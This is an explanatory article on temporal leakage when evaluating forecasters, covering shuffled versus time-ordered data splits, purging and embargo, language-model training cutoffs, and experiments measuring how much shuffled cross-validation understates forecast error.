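# Temporal Leakage in Evaluating AI Forecasters

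## Forecasts, data splits and temporal leakage

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches a model in training or testing. The forecast date is the date after which a forecaster may use no information. A model with this information scores better on the test than it will on events that have not happened yet. Temporal leakage is a form of data leakage, in which a model draws on something in the test that it would lack in real use. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found data leakage, affecting 329 papers in all. They regard that count as a lower bound.

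Forecasting is prone to temporal leakage because the quickest way to test a forecaster is on the past. A live forecast, recorded before the outcome exists, can take months to score. A backtest gives a result at once by scoring the forecaster on past events as if they were still in the future, but the outcomes are already in the data files, newspapers and web pages from which models get their information.

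### Dated records in a shuffled table

A model learns by adjusting its parameters to fit a set of examples. Testing it on those same examples shows little, since a model that had only memorised them would score perfectly. Researchers therefore fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. When data are scarce, they often use k-fold cross-validation, which is described in *Cross-validation*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn. They split the data into k parts, or folds, fit the model on all but one, and score it on the fold left out. They repeat this until every fold has been left out once, then report the average of the k scores.

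Researchers commonly assign rows to the training and test sets at random, which is called a random or shuffled split. This method assumes that the rows are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they all come from the same process and no row depends on the others, as with repeated rolls of a die. Under that assumption, a randomly chosen test row is as new to the model as any row that might appear later.

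Dated records usually violate the assumption, made when data are split at random, that records are independent. The table below gives invented figures for average income, in thousands of dollars, in three counties over six years. A recession hits all three counties in 2012. Six of the 18 county-years are randomly chosen as the test set, as they might be in one round of 3-fold cross-validation.

| County | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
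|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 41 | 37 (test) | 36 | 38 | 39 (test) |
| B | 30 | 31 | 28 | 27 (test) | 29 | 30 |
| C | 50 (test) | 52 (test) | 47 | 46 | 48 (test) | 50 |

Statisticians call data of this shape panel data: records of many units (here counties, elsewhere firms or countries), each observed at several dates.

A forecaster at the end of 2011 has two figures for county A, 40 and 41, and might reasonably forecast 41 for 2012, which misses by 4. The random split puts county A's 2012 figure in the test set but its 2013 and 2014 figures in the training set, so a model can average the 2011 and 2013 figures, 41 and 36, and miss by only 1.5. It can do better still by using county B, whose income fell from 31 to 28 in 2012. The same proportional fall takes county A from 41 to 37.0, which is almost exactly right. Neither method helps to forecast 2016, because both need data from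 the forecast year or later. Eight of the 12 training rows date from 2012 or later, and the forecaster at the end of 2011 would have had none of those eight.

County B's row helps because the recession is a common shock, an event that affects many units or series at the same date. County A's own neighbouring years help because income is autocorrelated. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, on a scale from −1 to 1. Utrecht University's teaching material explains that when it is positive, an unusually high value is likely to be followed by another high one, and a low value by another low one. The years next to a test row therefore contain much of the same information. The scikit-learn guide gives the same warning about news articles. If they are in order of publication, shuffling them puts test articles close in time to training articles and makes the score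 too high.

Stationarity also matters here. A series is stationary when its statistical properties, such as its mean, variance and autocorrelation, stay constant over time. Most business and economic series are far from stationary in their original units, according to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*; they trend, cycle or drift. When the level of a series drifts upward, a model trained only on past data has to predict values outside the range of its training set, which many machine-learning models do badly. Shuffling removes this difficulty by putting rows from the later, higher level in the training set.

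A random walk shows how much a shuffled split can lower the measured error. In a random walk each value is the previous value plus a random step, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where the steps are independent, average zero and have variance σ². No forecast of such a series can beat repeating the last value, and Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) use this fact in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* to show why every test needs that benchmark. The error of the repeated value is eₜ, so its average square is σ². If a shuffled split leaves both neighbours of the test row in training, the midpoint of the neighbours misses by (eₜ − eₜ₊₁)/2. The average square of that is σ²/2, half the lowest average that a real forecaster can achieve. Only a model that can use the later neighbour gains this way, and there is a proof that shuffling does no harm to certain models that predict a series purely from its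 own past values.

### Five ways to split

Researchers have several alternatives to a random split, and each leaves something different in the training set.

| Split | Which rows go where | What the model has in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Chance decides, whatever the date | Earlier and later rows of the test county, and other counties in the same year |
| Unit-blocked split | All rows of a county stay together, in training or in test | Nothing from the test county, but other counties in the test years and after |
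| Time-blocked split | Earlier years in training, later years in test | The past of every county, and nothing from the test years |
| Blocked cross-validation | Each contiguous stretch of years is the test set in turn | All years outside the stretch, later ones included |
| Rolling-origin evaluation | Repeated time-blocked tests with a forecast date that moves forward | Only the years before each forecast date |

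In the example of the invented counties, a unit-blocked split that holds out county A still trains on B and C in 2012, so the training data include the recession. Blocked cross-validation that holds out 2012 and 2013 removes one of the two years next to each test row, but the model still trains on 2011 and on the later years 2014 and 2015. A rolling-origin evaluation might train on 2010 to 2012 and test on 2013, then add 2013 to the training set and test on 2014. Reusing the 2013 test data for training is legitimate because a forecaster in 2014 would have those figures. The researcher can let the training period grow with each round or keep its length fixed by dropping the oldest years.

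A time-blocked split still leaves county A's earlier years in the training data. This is cross-sectional leakage, in which the same unit, or a very similar one, appears in both training and test data. In *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024) compare four ways of splitting a panel. They consider this leakage no problem when the aim is to forecast the same counties, but a serious one when the aim is to fill in figures for counties that have none.

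Even a correct split by date can leak information if the data were prepared incorrectly beforehand. Hewamalage and colleagues point to researchers who smooth or normalise a whole series before splitting it into training and test periods. The average they subtract from the training data then includes values from the test period.

### Measuring accuracy

Two of the four scores common in this field are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE). Lower is better for both. Suppose a forecaster has county A's income up to 2013, in thousands of dollars, and repeats that year's figure, 36, for 2014 and 2015. The true values are 38 and 39, so the errors are 2 and 3. The MAE is the average size of the errors, here 2.5, or $2,500. The MSE is the average of their squares, here (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, so it gives large errors more weight.

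The area under the curve (AUC) applies when the outcome is yes or no and the forecaster ranks cases by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event happened has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.75 means that the forecaster ranks three out of four such pairs correctly.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above that would have done better by answering 50% every time. Some papers use other versions of the score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses one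 that runs from 0 to 2, and *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020) reverses the sign so that higher is better. Scores from different papers can be compared only after checking which version each paper uses.

### Three kinds of AI forecaster

The oldest kind of AI forecaster is a model fitted to a table, such as a random forest, gradient-boosted trees or logistic regression. These models learn from rows like the county-years above, and the researcher who fits them also chooses how to split the data. If the split leaks, the researcher can make a new one and refit the model.

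A time series foundation model is trained on a large number of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. It extends the idea of a global model, which uses one set of parameters for many series. The user can cut off the new series at any forecast date, but the developer's training data may run past that date and may even include the series itself.

Language models forecast by answering questions in words, often with a search tool. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give the example of forecasting whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The forecast date is July 1, and the resolution date, when the outcome becomes known, is August 13, the day of the official release. The quarter has ended by July 1, but the question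 is still fair because the estimate has not been published, and Wang and colleagues go by when information is published, regardless of when the events took place.

### A training cutoff is a split by date

Every language model has a training cutoff, which is the developer's stated date for the latest text or data in its training. The cutoff splits past questions much as a researcher splits a dataset into training and test sets. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. A model with a cutoff in late 2024 may recall the answer, so they class the question as "leakage-eligible" for that model, while it is clean for a model with a cutoff in early 2023.

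A question that resolved before the cutoff is therefore like county A's 2012 row in the shuffled table. That row was never in the training set, but the model could infer its value from the rows around it. Leakage can occur even if the model never saw the question itself in training, which people often misunderstand. Zhang and Stadie describe the same effect in text, where whatever decides the outcome also produces news stories, statistics and commentary, and a model that trains on these can pick up the answer.

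A training cutoff differs from an ordinary data split in two ways. A row is either in the training set or not, but a model's effective cutoff can vary by source and topic, as Cheng and colleagues found in 2024, according to *OracleProto* (2026). An outside evaluator also cannot retrain a large language model on only the text from before an earlier date. The practical remedy is to use questions dated after the cutoff. Wang and colleagues set all 287 of their questions at July 1, 2026, after the pretraining cutoff of every model they tested. They point out that such a set expires once developers train models on text from after its date.

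Their rule is stricter than Zhang and Stadie's, and the difference matters for questions whose forecast date falls before the training cutoff and whose resolution date falls after it. For example, with a forecast date of March 1, a cutoff of May 1 and a resolution date of August 1, the model cannot have read the outcome, so the question passes Zhang and Stadie's test. But the model may have read two months of news that a forecaster on March 1 did not have. That is also temporal leakage by the definition above, though presumably a milder form. It differs from recency, a model's legitimate advantage on events close to its training cutoff, which comes from information that predates the forecast.

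### Routes for later information

Later information can reach a forecaster by six routes, and closing one of them does not close the rest.

- Rows: a shuffled split puts records from after the test date into the training set.
- Predictors: a column may hold figures that nobody had at the forecast date, such as the same year's unemployment rate in a forecast of income, or, as Cerqua and colleagues add, a statistic that an agency revised later.
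- Related series: when a model trains on many series, one of them may run past another's forecast date, so that a common shock such as COVID-19 is in the training data before the test series reaches it.
- Training text: a language model's training data may include reports from after the forecast date, the report of the outcome among them.
- Search results: later pages get past a search tool's date filter because their date labels are unreliable, a problem that *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes, or because an old web address now shows updated text.
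- Choice of questions: people who write questions about the past know what came next, and in an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) they are less likely to ask about the 2025 results of a company that has since shut down, so that the questions they do ask favour companies that survived.

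## When shuffled cross-validation uses the future

How much a shuffled split lowers the measured error depends on how well the model can use later data. A model that has the date as a predictor can do this extensively, because it can interpolate over time. For such a model, the reduction can be calculated exactly on the random walk introduced above, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, with steps of variance 1. The model draws a straight line between two known points, but after the last known point it can only repeat the last value.

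### Interpolating a random walk

Suppose a missing point lies a steps after one known point and b steps before another. The earlier value differs from the missing one by the sum of a steps, which has variance a, and the later value differs by the sum of b steps, which has variance b. These errors are independent because they come from different steps, so the best estimate weights each known value in inverse proportion to its error variance. This estimate lies on the straight line between the two known points, and its error variance is ab/(a + b).

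When both neighbours are in training, a and b are both 1 and the error variance is 0.5, as in the earlier midpoint example. In shuffled 5-fold cross-validation, each neighbour has about a one in five chance of being in the test fold too, so the average error variance is higher. Averaging ab/(a + b) over the possible distances gives 0.58.

If we hold out 20 consecutive points from the middle of the series, the nearest known points are at positions 0 and 21. The j-th missing point then has a = j and b = 21 − j, so its error variance is j(21 − j)/21, or j − j²/21. Over the 20 points, j averages 10.5 and j² averages 143.5, so the error variance averages 10.5 − 143.5/21 = 3.67.

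A forecaster predicting the same 20 points from position 0 has no later value to interpolate toward, so the forecast repeats the last known value. The error at the j-th point is the sum of j steps, and the error variance averages 10.5 over the 20 points.

Holding out a block instead of shuffled points multiplies the measured error by about six or seven, but the result is still only about a third of the forecaster's error. Longer blocks do not close this gap. For a block of n points, the average error is (n + 2)/6 under blocked cross-validation and (n + 1)/2 for the forecaster, and as n grows the forecaster's error approaches three times the blocked one. The gap remains because blocked cross-validation leaves the value just after the block in the training set, and the model can use it to infer where the series went. Removing this leak requires training only on earlier dates.

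### Why pure autoregressions are an exception

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for a purely autoregressive model with uncorrelated errors, which seems to contradict the result above. A purely autoregressive model predicts a series only from its own previous values. The row for date t has yₜ as its target and, say, yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂ as its predictors, with no column for the date. The errors are uncorrelated when the model's error at one date is not correlated with its errors at other dates.

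Some algebra shows where the two results part. Write yₜ = µₜ + εₜ, where µₜ is the part that past values determine and εₜ is a new shock with variance σ². If the model predicts mₜ, its squared error is

(yₜ − mₜ)² = εₜ² + (µₜ − mₜ)² + 2εₜ(µₜ − mₜ).

The first term averages σ², which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the error from learning µₜ imperfectly. The third averages zero on new data, because nothing the model learned can depend on a shock that has not happened. In cross-validation, the model may have learned from rows that the shock affected, so that mₜ moves with εₜ. The third term is then negative on average, and the measured error is too low.

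The midpoint forecast of the random walk is an extreme case. Here µₜ is yₜ₋₁ and the midpoint equals yₜ₋₁ + (eₜ + eₜ₊₁)/2, so the prediction already includes half of the shock eₜ. The three terms average 1, 0.5 and −1, which add up to 0.5.

An autoregression can do this much less. Suppose a model has to learn the coefficient 0.9 in the stationary series yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, again with unit variance. After a shuffle, the row for date t + 1, which has yₜ as its predictor, may well be in training, in which case the shock eₜ has reached the training data. But the model predicts yₜ by multiplying yₜ₋₁ by its estimated coefficient, so the shock can affect the prediction only through that estimate, and one shock among 1,000 rows barely changes it. The third term is therefore close to zero, and the shuffled score is close to what new data would give.

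*Cross validation for time series* (R-bloggers, 2016), a reprinted post by Hyndman, includes an example in which leakage through a single coefficient has little effect. Hyndman models the Dow Jones index as a random walk with drift, where the only thing to learn is the average daily change. Estimating the drift once from the whole series, including the test values, gives a root mean squared error of 22.50. Re-estimating it at every forecast date from earlier data alone gives 22.68, less than 1% more.

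The exception is useful because k-fold cross-validation trains on most of the data and tests on all of it, while a time-blocked split tests only on the last part. Bergmeir and colleagues also report that k-fold did better than such a split in a simulation study and a real example.

The argument goes back to Burman and Nolan (1992), who claimed in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions* that cross-validation works unaltered when the observations have a martingale-like structure, meaning roughly that each error averages zero given everything before it. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, replies that this condition is too weak. It rules out predicting a shock from earlier data, but cross-validation also trains on later data, which the shock helped produce. The third term is therefore not exactly zero in general, even for a correctly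 specified autoregression. Lusompa works through leave-one-out cross-validation, where the term is certain to be zero for the last observation, the only one whose training data all precede it.

Lusompa's proof is sound, but it shows only that the bias exists, not how large it is. Under general conditions the bias disappears as the sample grows, so in a long series it probably matters little for the measured error. It could matter more when a researcher uses cross-validation to choose between models that score almost the same, since the bias differs from model to model and can change their ranking. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, raise a related concern about short series. In their simulations, scoring each test point separately led cross-validation to pick the worse of two models more often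 as serial dependence grew.

### What breaks the exception

Adding the date to an autoregression is enough to make shuffled cross-validation leak the future. In the series with coefficient 0.9, the lowest possible mean squared error one step ahead is 1. A flexible model that also has the date can learn the level of the series around each training date, and when both neighbouring values are in the training set, the lowest possible error falls to 1/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.55. In real use, every new date lies beyond the training range, so the date doesn't help. A trend term also leaks, because a line fitted to the whole series slopes towards its final values. Many tables contain the date in another form, such as a year, a row number or a count of days since launch.

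Overlapping targets cause the same problem even without a date column. Suppose each row's target is the total change over the next 20 days. The targets of two adjacent rows share 19 of their 20 days, so they have a correlation of 0.95 even if the daily changes are pure noise. In general, when targets cover H days, the targets of rows d days apart have a correlation of (H − d)/H for d < H and zero otherwise. The model's errors are then correlated too, which violates the condition in the theorem.

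Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, tested how much apparent skill shuffled cross-validation can create. The data were 3,000 independent random returns, and the target was the sum of the next 20, so nothing could predict it. For each test row, the model found the training row with the most similar four moving averages of past returns and copied its target. Moving averages change slowly, so the most similar row was often only a day or two away, and its target was nearly the same sum. Shuffled 5-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.318 between predictions and outcomes, averaged over eight runs. When the five folds were contiguous blocks, the correlation was 0.004, because only rows near the edges of a block had training rows close to them in time.

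Li also left out all training rows within a chosen distance of each test row. The false correlation was 0.340 with nothing left out, 0.134 with two rows left out on each side, 0.040 with six, and about zero with 14 or more. Blocks work here but not on the random walk because dependence in Li's data ends completely after 20 days, while each step of a random walk affects all later values.

Misspecification is harder to spot. A model that omits a lag it needs will make similar errors at nearby dates. Suppose adjacent errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If a flexible model has fitted the neighbouring row closely, error included, and predicts the same error for the test row, its error variance will be 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. A forecaster with the same predictors but without that row would have an error variance of 1.

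Researchers can test for this with CVar, an R function documented by Caceres and Hyndman. It runs k-fold cross-validation on an autoregression, then applies a Ljung–Box test for autocorrelation in the errors. If the test finds any, they advise against using the cross-validated score, since it can be too low. In their example, a neural network with 11 lags fitted to a yearly lynx series from 1821 to 1934, the p-value is 0.45, far above the 0.05 threshold at which they would discard the result. That is some reassurance, though the test has limited power on a series of 114 points.

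Non-stationarity can invalidate the theorem's conclusion even when the model has every lag it needs and its shocks are independent. Suppose yₜ = c·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ for 1,000 rows, with c = 0.2 in the first 500 and c = 0.8 in the rest. A forecaster who has seen only the first half uses 0.2 and has an average squared error of about 2 in the second half, of which 1 comes from the shocks and 1 from the wrong coefficient. A shuffled split trains on rows from both halves, estimates a coefficient of about 0.64, and has an error of about 1.07 in the second half. Its error is lower because it trains on rows from after the change, which no forecaster could have had at the time. Most economic series are non-stationary in their original units, so the stationarity condition often fails in practice.

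Li's theory allows for the exception because it includes models that cannot exploit the leak, but the paper's practical advice rules out shuffled k-fold cross-validation on any data with serial dependence. This stricter rule is safer for a researcher who has not checked all four conditions, since the forecaster usually looks better than it is when one of them fails.

### Deleting the neighbours

If the harm comes from training rows close to the test rows, the obvious fix is to delete those training rows. Statisticians and financial researchers have each developed versions of this fix.

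Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation in 1994. Each row in turn is the test set. The researcher deletes the h rows on each side of it, fits the model on the remaining rows and scores it on the test row. With h = 0 this is ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation. The gap should be long enough that the dependence between the test row and the nearest training row has mostly died out.

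Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, objected that h-block cross-validation is inconsistent for model selection, meaning that its probability of picking the right model does not approach 1 as the data grow. Shao had proved in 1993 that leave-one-out cross-validation has the same flaw, and that letting the test sets take up almost the whole sample fixes it. Racine's hv-block method therefore enlarges the test set. For each row, it tests on a block of 2v + 1 rows centred on that row and removes h more rows on each side of the block from the training data.

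Racine presented hv-block cross-validation as consistent, but *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) found that the argument wrongly assumed the test sets form a balanced incomplete block design (BIBD). In a BIBD, every pair of rows appears together in the same number of test sets, which is impossible with contiguous blocks. With v = 50, for example, rows 500 and 501 share 100 test blocks, while rows 100 and 900 share none. Whether hv-block is consistent remains an open question. The correction concerns model selection, and the gap is still useful for keeping near neighbours out of training.

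In finance, the usual methods for limiting leakage are purging and embargo, which López de Prado set out in a 2018 textbook on machine learning for investors. Both start from k-fold cross-validation with contiguous folds. For example, 1,000 daily rows might be split into five folds of 200, with rows 401 to 600 as the test fold and each row's target covering the next 20 days.

1. Purging deletes training rows whose targets overlap those of the test rows. Row 395's target covers days 396 to 415, which fall mostly inside the test period, so it has to go. Li's version deletes as many rows on each side as the target has days, here rows 381 to 400 and 601 to 620.
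2. An embargo deletes a further stretch after the test fold, say rows 621 to 630. Rows there no longer share a target with the test fold, but their predictors may still come from it. A 40-day average computed on day 625 includes 15 days of the test period.
3. The researcher fits the model on the remaining 750 rows, scores it on the test fold, and repeats the procedure for the other four folds.

The table below compares the number of training rows lost in a series of 1,000 rows when the test set is away from both ends. The gap is always 20 rows, and the embargo, where there is one, is 10 rows.

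| Method | Test rows per round | Rows deleted | Rows left for training | Training includes later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked cross-validation, 5 folds | 200 | 0 | 800 | Yes |
| h-block, h = 20 | 1 | 40 | 959 | Yes |
| hv-block, v = 50, h = 20 | 101 | 40 | 859 | Yes |
| Purged 5-fold | 200 | 40 | 760 | Yes |
| Purged 5-fold with embargo | 200 | 50 | 750 | Yes |
| Rolling-origin, ten blocks from row 501 | 50 | 20 | 480 to 930 | No |

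The gaps remove little of the data here because the series is long and its dependence is short. The main drawback of h-block is computing time, since it fits the model 1,000 times. hv-block leaves far less data for training if the researcher follows Shao's condition, which requires the training share to shrink towards zero. For purging with an embargo, Li advises a total gap of the target's length plus two or three times the period over which dependence fades. If the target covers 60 days and dependence fades over 40, the gap is 140 to 180 rows on the later side of the fold alone, compared with 200 rows in the test fold. Using fewer, larger folds makes the gap smaller relative to the test fold, but each model then trains on less data.

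Another option is to keep the rows and adjust the score. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* gives a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation is suitable for correlated data, and a corrected error estimate for many settings where it is not.

### Why a gap does not restore time order

Every method in the table except rolling-origin evaluation still trains on rows from after the test period. In the random walk the effect of a gap is easy to calculate. Hold out the same 20 points and delete the next g points as well, so that the nearest later value is at position 21 + g. By the same steps as before, the average error variance is

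10.5 − 143.5/(21 + g).

For a random walk with unit-variance steps, a forecaster who sees only the past predicts a 20-point test block with a mean squared error of 10.5. If the model also trains on the data immediately after the block, the error can fall to 3.67. Leaving a gap of 20 points after the block raises this to 7.0, and a gap of 100 raises it to 9.3. To come within 5% of the forecaster's error, the researcher has to delete about 250 points to test 20.

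Li proves a general bound on the bias from later training data. If no single prediction can lose more than M points, the bias is at most 2M times a coefficient, between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the series up to one date depends on the series from a given number of steps later onward. The bound depends on how close the nearest later row is, not on how many later rows there are. If dependence fades exponentially, a modest gap makes the coefficient tiny and purging works well. In a long random walk, the coefficient stays near 1 at any practical gap, so the bound is uninformative.

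A wider gap also leaves fewer rows for training. Another of Li's results shows that if a method trains on at least 80% of the sample in every round and uses any later data, some later training row must be within 20% of the sample's length of a test row. In a series of 1,000 rows, the gap can therefore be at most 200 rows, which is less than the 250 needed for the random walk.

Changes of regime are a separate problem, and a wider gap does little to fix it. In the series whose coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after row 500, if we hold out rows 501 to 600, purge 20 rows on each side and embargo ten more, the model still trains on 370 rows from the new regime. It estimates a coefficient of about 0.60 and has an average squared error of about 1.11 on the held-out block, where a forecaster at row 500 would have had about 2. This advantage comes from training on the new regime rather than from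 nearby rows resembling each other, so deleting nearby rows cannot remove it.

Financial researchers who use purging know of the problem. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) deletes five days of data on each side of every test interval. The paper acknowledges that its model is still sometimes tested on data from before its training period, which a practitioner would never do. For some analyses, it therefore trains on the earlier part of the sample and tests on the later part.

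Respecting time order also has drawbacks, which Li's simplest inequality captures. If all training data must precede the test data, the smallest training share plus the share of the sample tested cannot exceed 1. For instance, testing on the last 60% of 1,000 rows leaves at most 400 rows for training in the first round. Rolling-origin evaluation reaches this limit. Its early rounds train on less data than the final model will have, so its average error tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on how fast the model improves with more data. It also never tests the earliest years, so the score excludes forecasts of any recession in those years.

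These errors usually run in the opposite direction from leakage, so they are the lesser worry when estimating how well a forecaster would have done. They can matter more when comparing many settings of one model, because a small training set favours simple models. Li advises choosing the settings with purged cross-validation, then measuring accuracy on a final stretch of later data that played no part in the choice. The held-out data are needed because picking the best score also favours whichever setting benefits most from a leak. Even without a leak, the best of 100 equally good settings can look better than it is by up to about three standard errors.

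## Experiments on single time series

Shuffled cross-validation is valid for autoregressions under certain conditions, but researchers seldom know whether a real series meets them. Several groups have therefore run experiments to test different ways of splitting the data. They use each split to estimate a model's error from only the earlier part of a series, then compare the estimate with the model's error on the later part.

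### How to test a split

The procedure is much the same in most of these studies:

1. The researchers set aside the last part of the series, usually 20% or 30%, to stand in for the future.
2. They apply the split under test, such as shuffled 10-fold cross-validation, to the earlier part and record the estimated error.
3. They refit the model on the whole of the earlier part and measure its error on the later part.
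4. They subtract the later error from the estimate.

If the estimate is 8 and the later error is 10, the difference is −2 and the split was optimistic. The quality of the model does not matter when judging the split. If a bad model has an estimated error of 50 and a later error of 50, the split's estimate was exact.

The average difference over many series is the bias of the split. The average absolute difference also includes noise. Suppose one split gives an estimate 10% too low on every series, while another is 30% too low on half of them and 30% too high on the rest. The second is unbiased, but a researcher with only one series would be better off with the first.

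The later part is also a single period, and if the series starts to behave differently just as that period begins, every split will give a poor estimate of the error on it. Researchers therefore compare the splits on the same series and repeat the comparison on many series.

### Stationary series

The early experiments favoured cross-validation. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez (2012) found that, for stationary series, cross-validation estimated the error on later data more accurately than a single test on the last part of the series. They found no practical problem with shuffling but still recommended contiguous blocks. In *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez (2014) reported a similar result for forecasts of whether a series will rise or fall.

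Bergmeir and colleagues supplemented their 2018 theorem on autoregressions with simulations of three stationary processes. In the first, each value depends on the previous three. In the second, each value depends on the current random shock and the one before it. The third is a seasonal model fitted to monthly accidental deaths in the United States. They generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each process. Cross-validation gave more accurate estimates than a single test on the last part of the series, provided the model was correctly specified.

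The number of test rows explains much of this. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (*Evaluating time series forecasting models*, 2020) repeated the simulations with a wider range of splits. The earlier part of each simulated series had 140 values, which give 135 rows when the model uses five lags. A single test on the last 30% scores about 40 of those rows, while cross-validation scores all 135. If the errors are roughly independent, the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so the cross-validated score has a little over half the noise of the single test.

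Cross-validation also beat the single test on all three processes in this repetition. But on the first process, time-blocked tests repeated over several periods did better than shuffled cross-validation. Cerqueira and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments were biased towards cross-validation, because they averaged its error over many folds but ran the time-blocked test only once. They also object that those experiments used only stationary series, most of them artificial.

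### Real series

For their main experiment, Cerqueira and colleagues collected 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology, each with at least 500 observations. They used a statistical test to class 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. They compared 11 ways of splitting the data, using three kinds of model that predicted the next value from past values alone. The 2018 theorem can apply to models of this kind.

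On the non-stationary series, repeated holdout, which repeats a time-blocked test from ten randomly chosen forecast dates, was the most accurate method. Blocked cross-validation came next and shuffled cross-validation came last. On the stationary series, blocked cross-validation was the most accurate, and shuffled cross-validation was again among the worst. Its poor performance on stationary series is a reason for caution in applying the theorem. Presumably many of the fitted models missed some of the dependence in the data, so their errors were correlated.

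The result for stationary series is less secure than the one for non-stationary series. In a 2019 preprint of the same study, with only 62 real series, shuffled cross-validation ranked best on the 31 stationary ones and near the bottom on the 31 non-stationary ones. In the later version, with 97 stationary series, it ranked among the worst on them, so the ranking evidently depends on which series a researcher collects. The repeated holdout was at or near the top on non-stationary series in both versions.

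The direction of the errors agrees with the theory. In the published version, most splits overestimated the later error, but shuffled cross-validation underestimated it. So did a variant that shuffles the rows and then deletes the training rows close to each test row. When the test rows are scattered, this deletion can remove most of the training data. With ten folds and a gap of ten rows on each side, a row stays in the training set only if neither it nor any of its 20 neighbours is in the test fold, which has a probability of 0.9²¹, or about 11%. Training on so few rows should make the estimated error too high, but the estimate was too low, perhaps because the remaining rows still came from every part of the series, including the parts after the test row.

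One of the time-ordered methods, which refits the model after every observation and then forecasts the next one, was also optimistic. Leakage cannot be the reason, because the model is never fitted to later information. The more likely reason is that the experimenters did not refit the model during the final 30%, so its training data was older there than when the method was estimating its error. An estimate is reliable only if the user will refit the model as often as the tester did.

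### The size of the bias

Ranks show which split's estimate came closest to the later error, but not how close. Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) report the size of this gap for a related task in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*. They had native speakers label about 1.5 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, and trained a classifier to reproduce the labels. They then made 138 pairs of datasets from these tweets. In each pair, the earlier dataset was used for training and estimation, and the next 10,000 tweets, or however many remained, served as the future data.

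They scored the classifier with Krippendorff's Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because a higher score is better, a positive difference here means that the estimate was too optimistic. The median differences were:

| Split | Median difference from the later score |
|---|---|
| Shuffled 10-fold cross-validation | +0.046 |
| Blocked 10-fold cross-validation, two versions | +0.009 and +0.013 |
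| Time-blocked tests, three versions | −0.020, −0.023 and −0.031 |

The shuffled estimate was too high by about a tenth of a typical score, which was a little over 0.4. It was the highest of the six estimates in all 13 languages, though in English and Portuguese it was still slightly below the later score. The bias was largest in Albanian, where the median difference was 0.206 even though three of the four later scores were only about 0.1. That figure is an extreme case, because Mozetič and colleagues rate the Albanian labels as poor in quality. Blocked cross-validation was more accurate than shuffled cross-validation at the 1% significance level, and the best blocked and best time-blocked methods did not differ significantly.

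The classifier had no dates among its predictors and did not forecast anything. Shuffling still helped it, presumably because tweets from the same weeks share topics and vocabulary and appeared in both the training and test sets.

The clearest figures for numerical forecasts come from Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EasyResearch*, who built forecasting software and tested it on 15 real series, including airline passengers and the flow of the Nile. They scored machine-learning models with shuffled 5-fold cross-validation on the first 70% of each series, then measured the best model's error on the last 30%. The shuffled estimate was too low by 19% on average and by a median of 25%. It was too low on nine series and too high on the other six. The error on the last 30% was more than twice the estimate for Johnson & Johnson's earnings, but a little over half the estimate for UK car drivers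 killed.

Some of this bias comes from reporting the winning model's score, not from leakage. Hassanat and Altarawneh avoid this by choosing the model with rolling-origin tests and then scoring it on a separate final stretch. That score was within 1.5% of the later error on average, but on any one series it was typically wrong by a factor of 1.46, compared with 1.48 for the shuffled estimate. With 15 series, the difference in bias between the two was not significant (p = 0.1).

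The bias can be much smaller when the predictors carry little information from one row to the next. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a tree-based model of solar power output had an error of 11.02% under shuffled 10-fold cross-validation. Three stricter tests gave errors of 11.61% to 11.69%, so shuffling lowered the error by about 6% in relative terms. When the model used only weather predictors, the four errors differed by at most 0.25 percentage points.

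One of the three stricter tests was cross-validation that kept the hours of each day together but still let the model train on later days. Its results agreed with those of the two tests that trained only on the past. In this case the leak came almost entirely from neighbouring hours, which shared lagged and daily predictors, and training on later days added very little.

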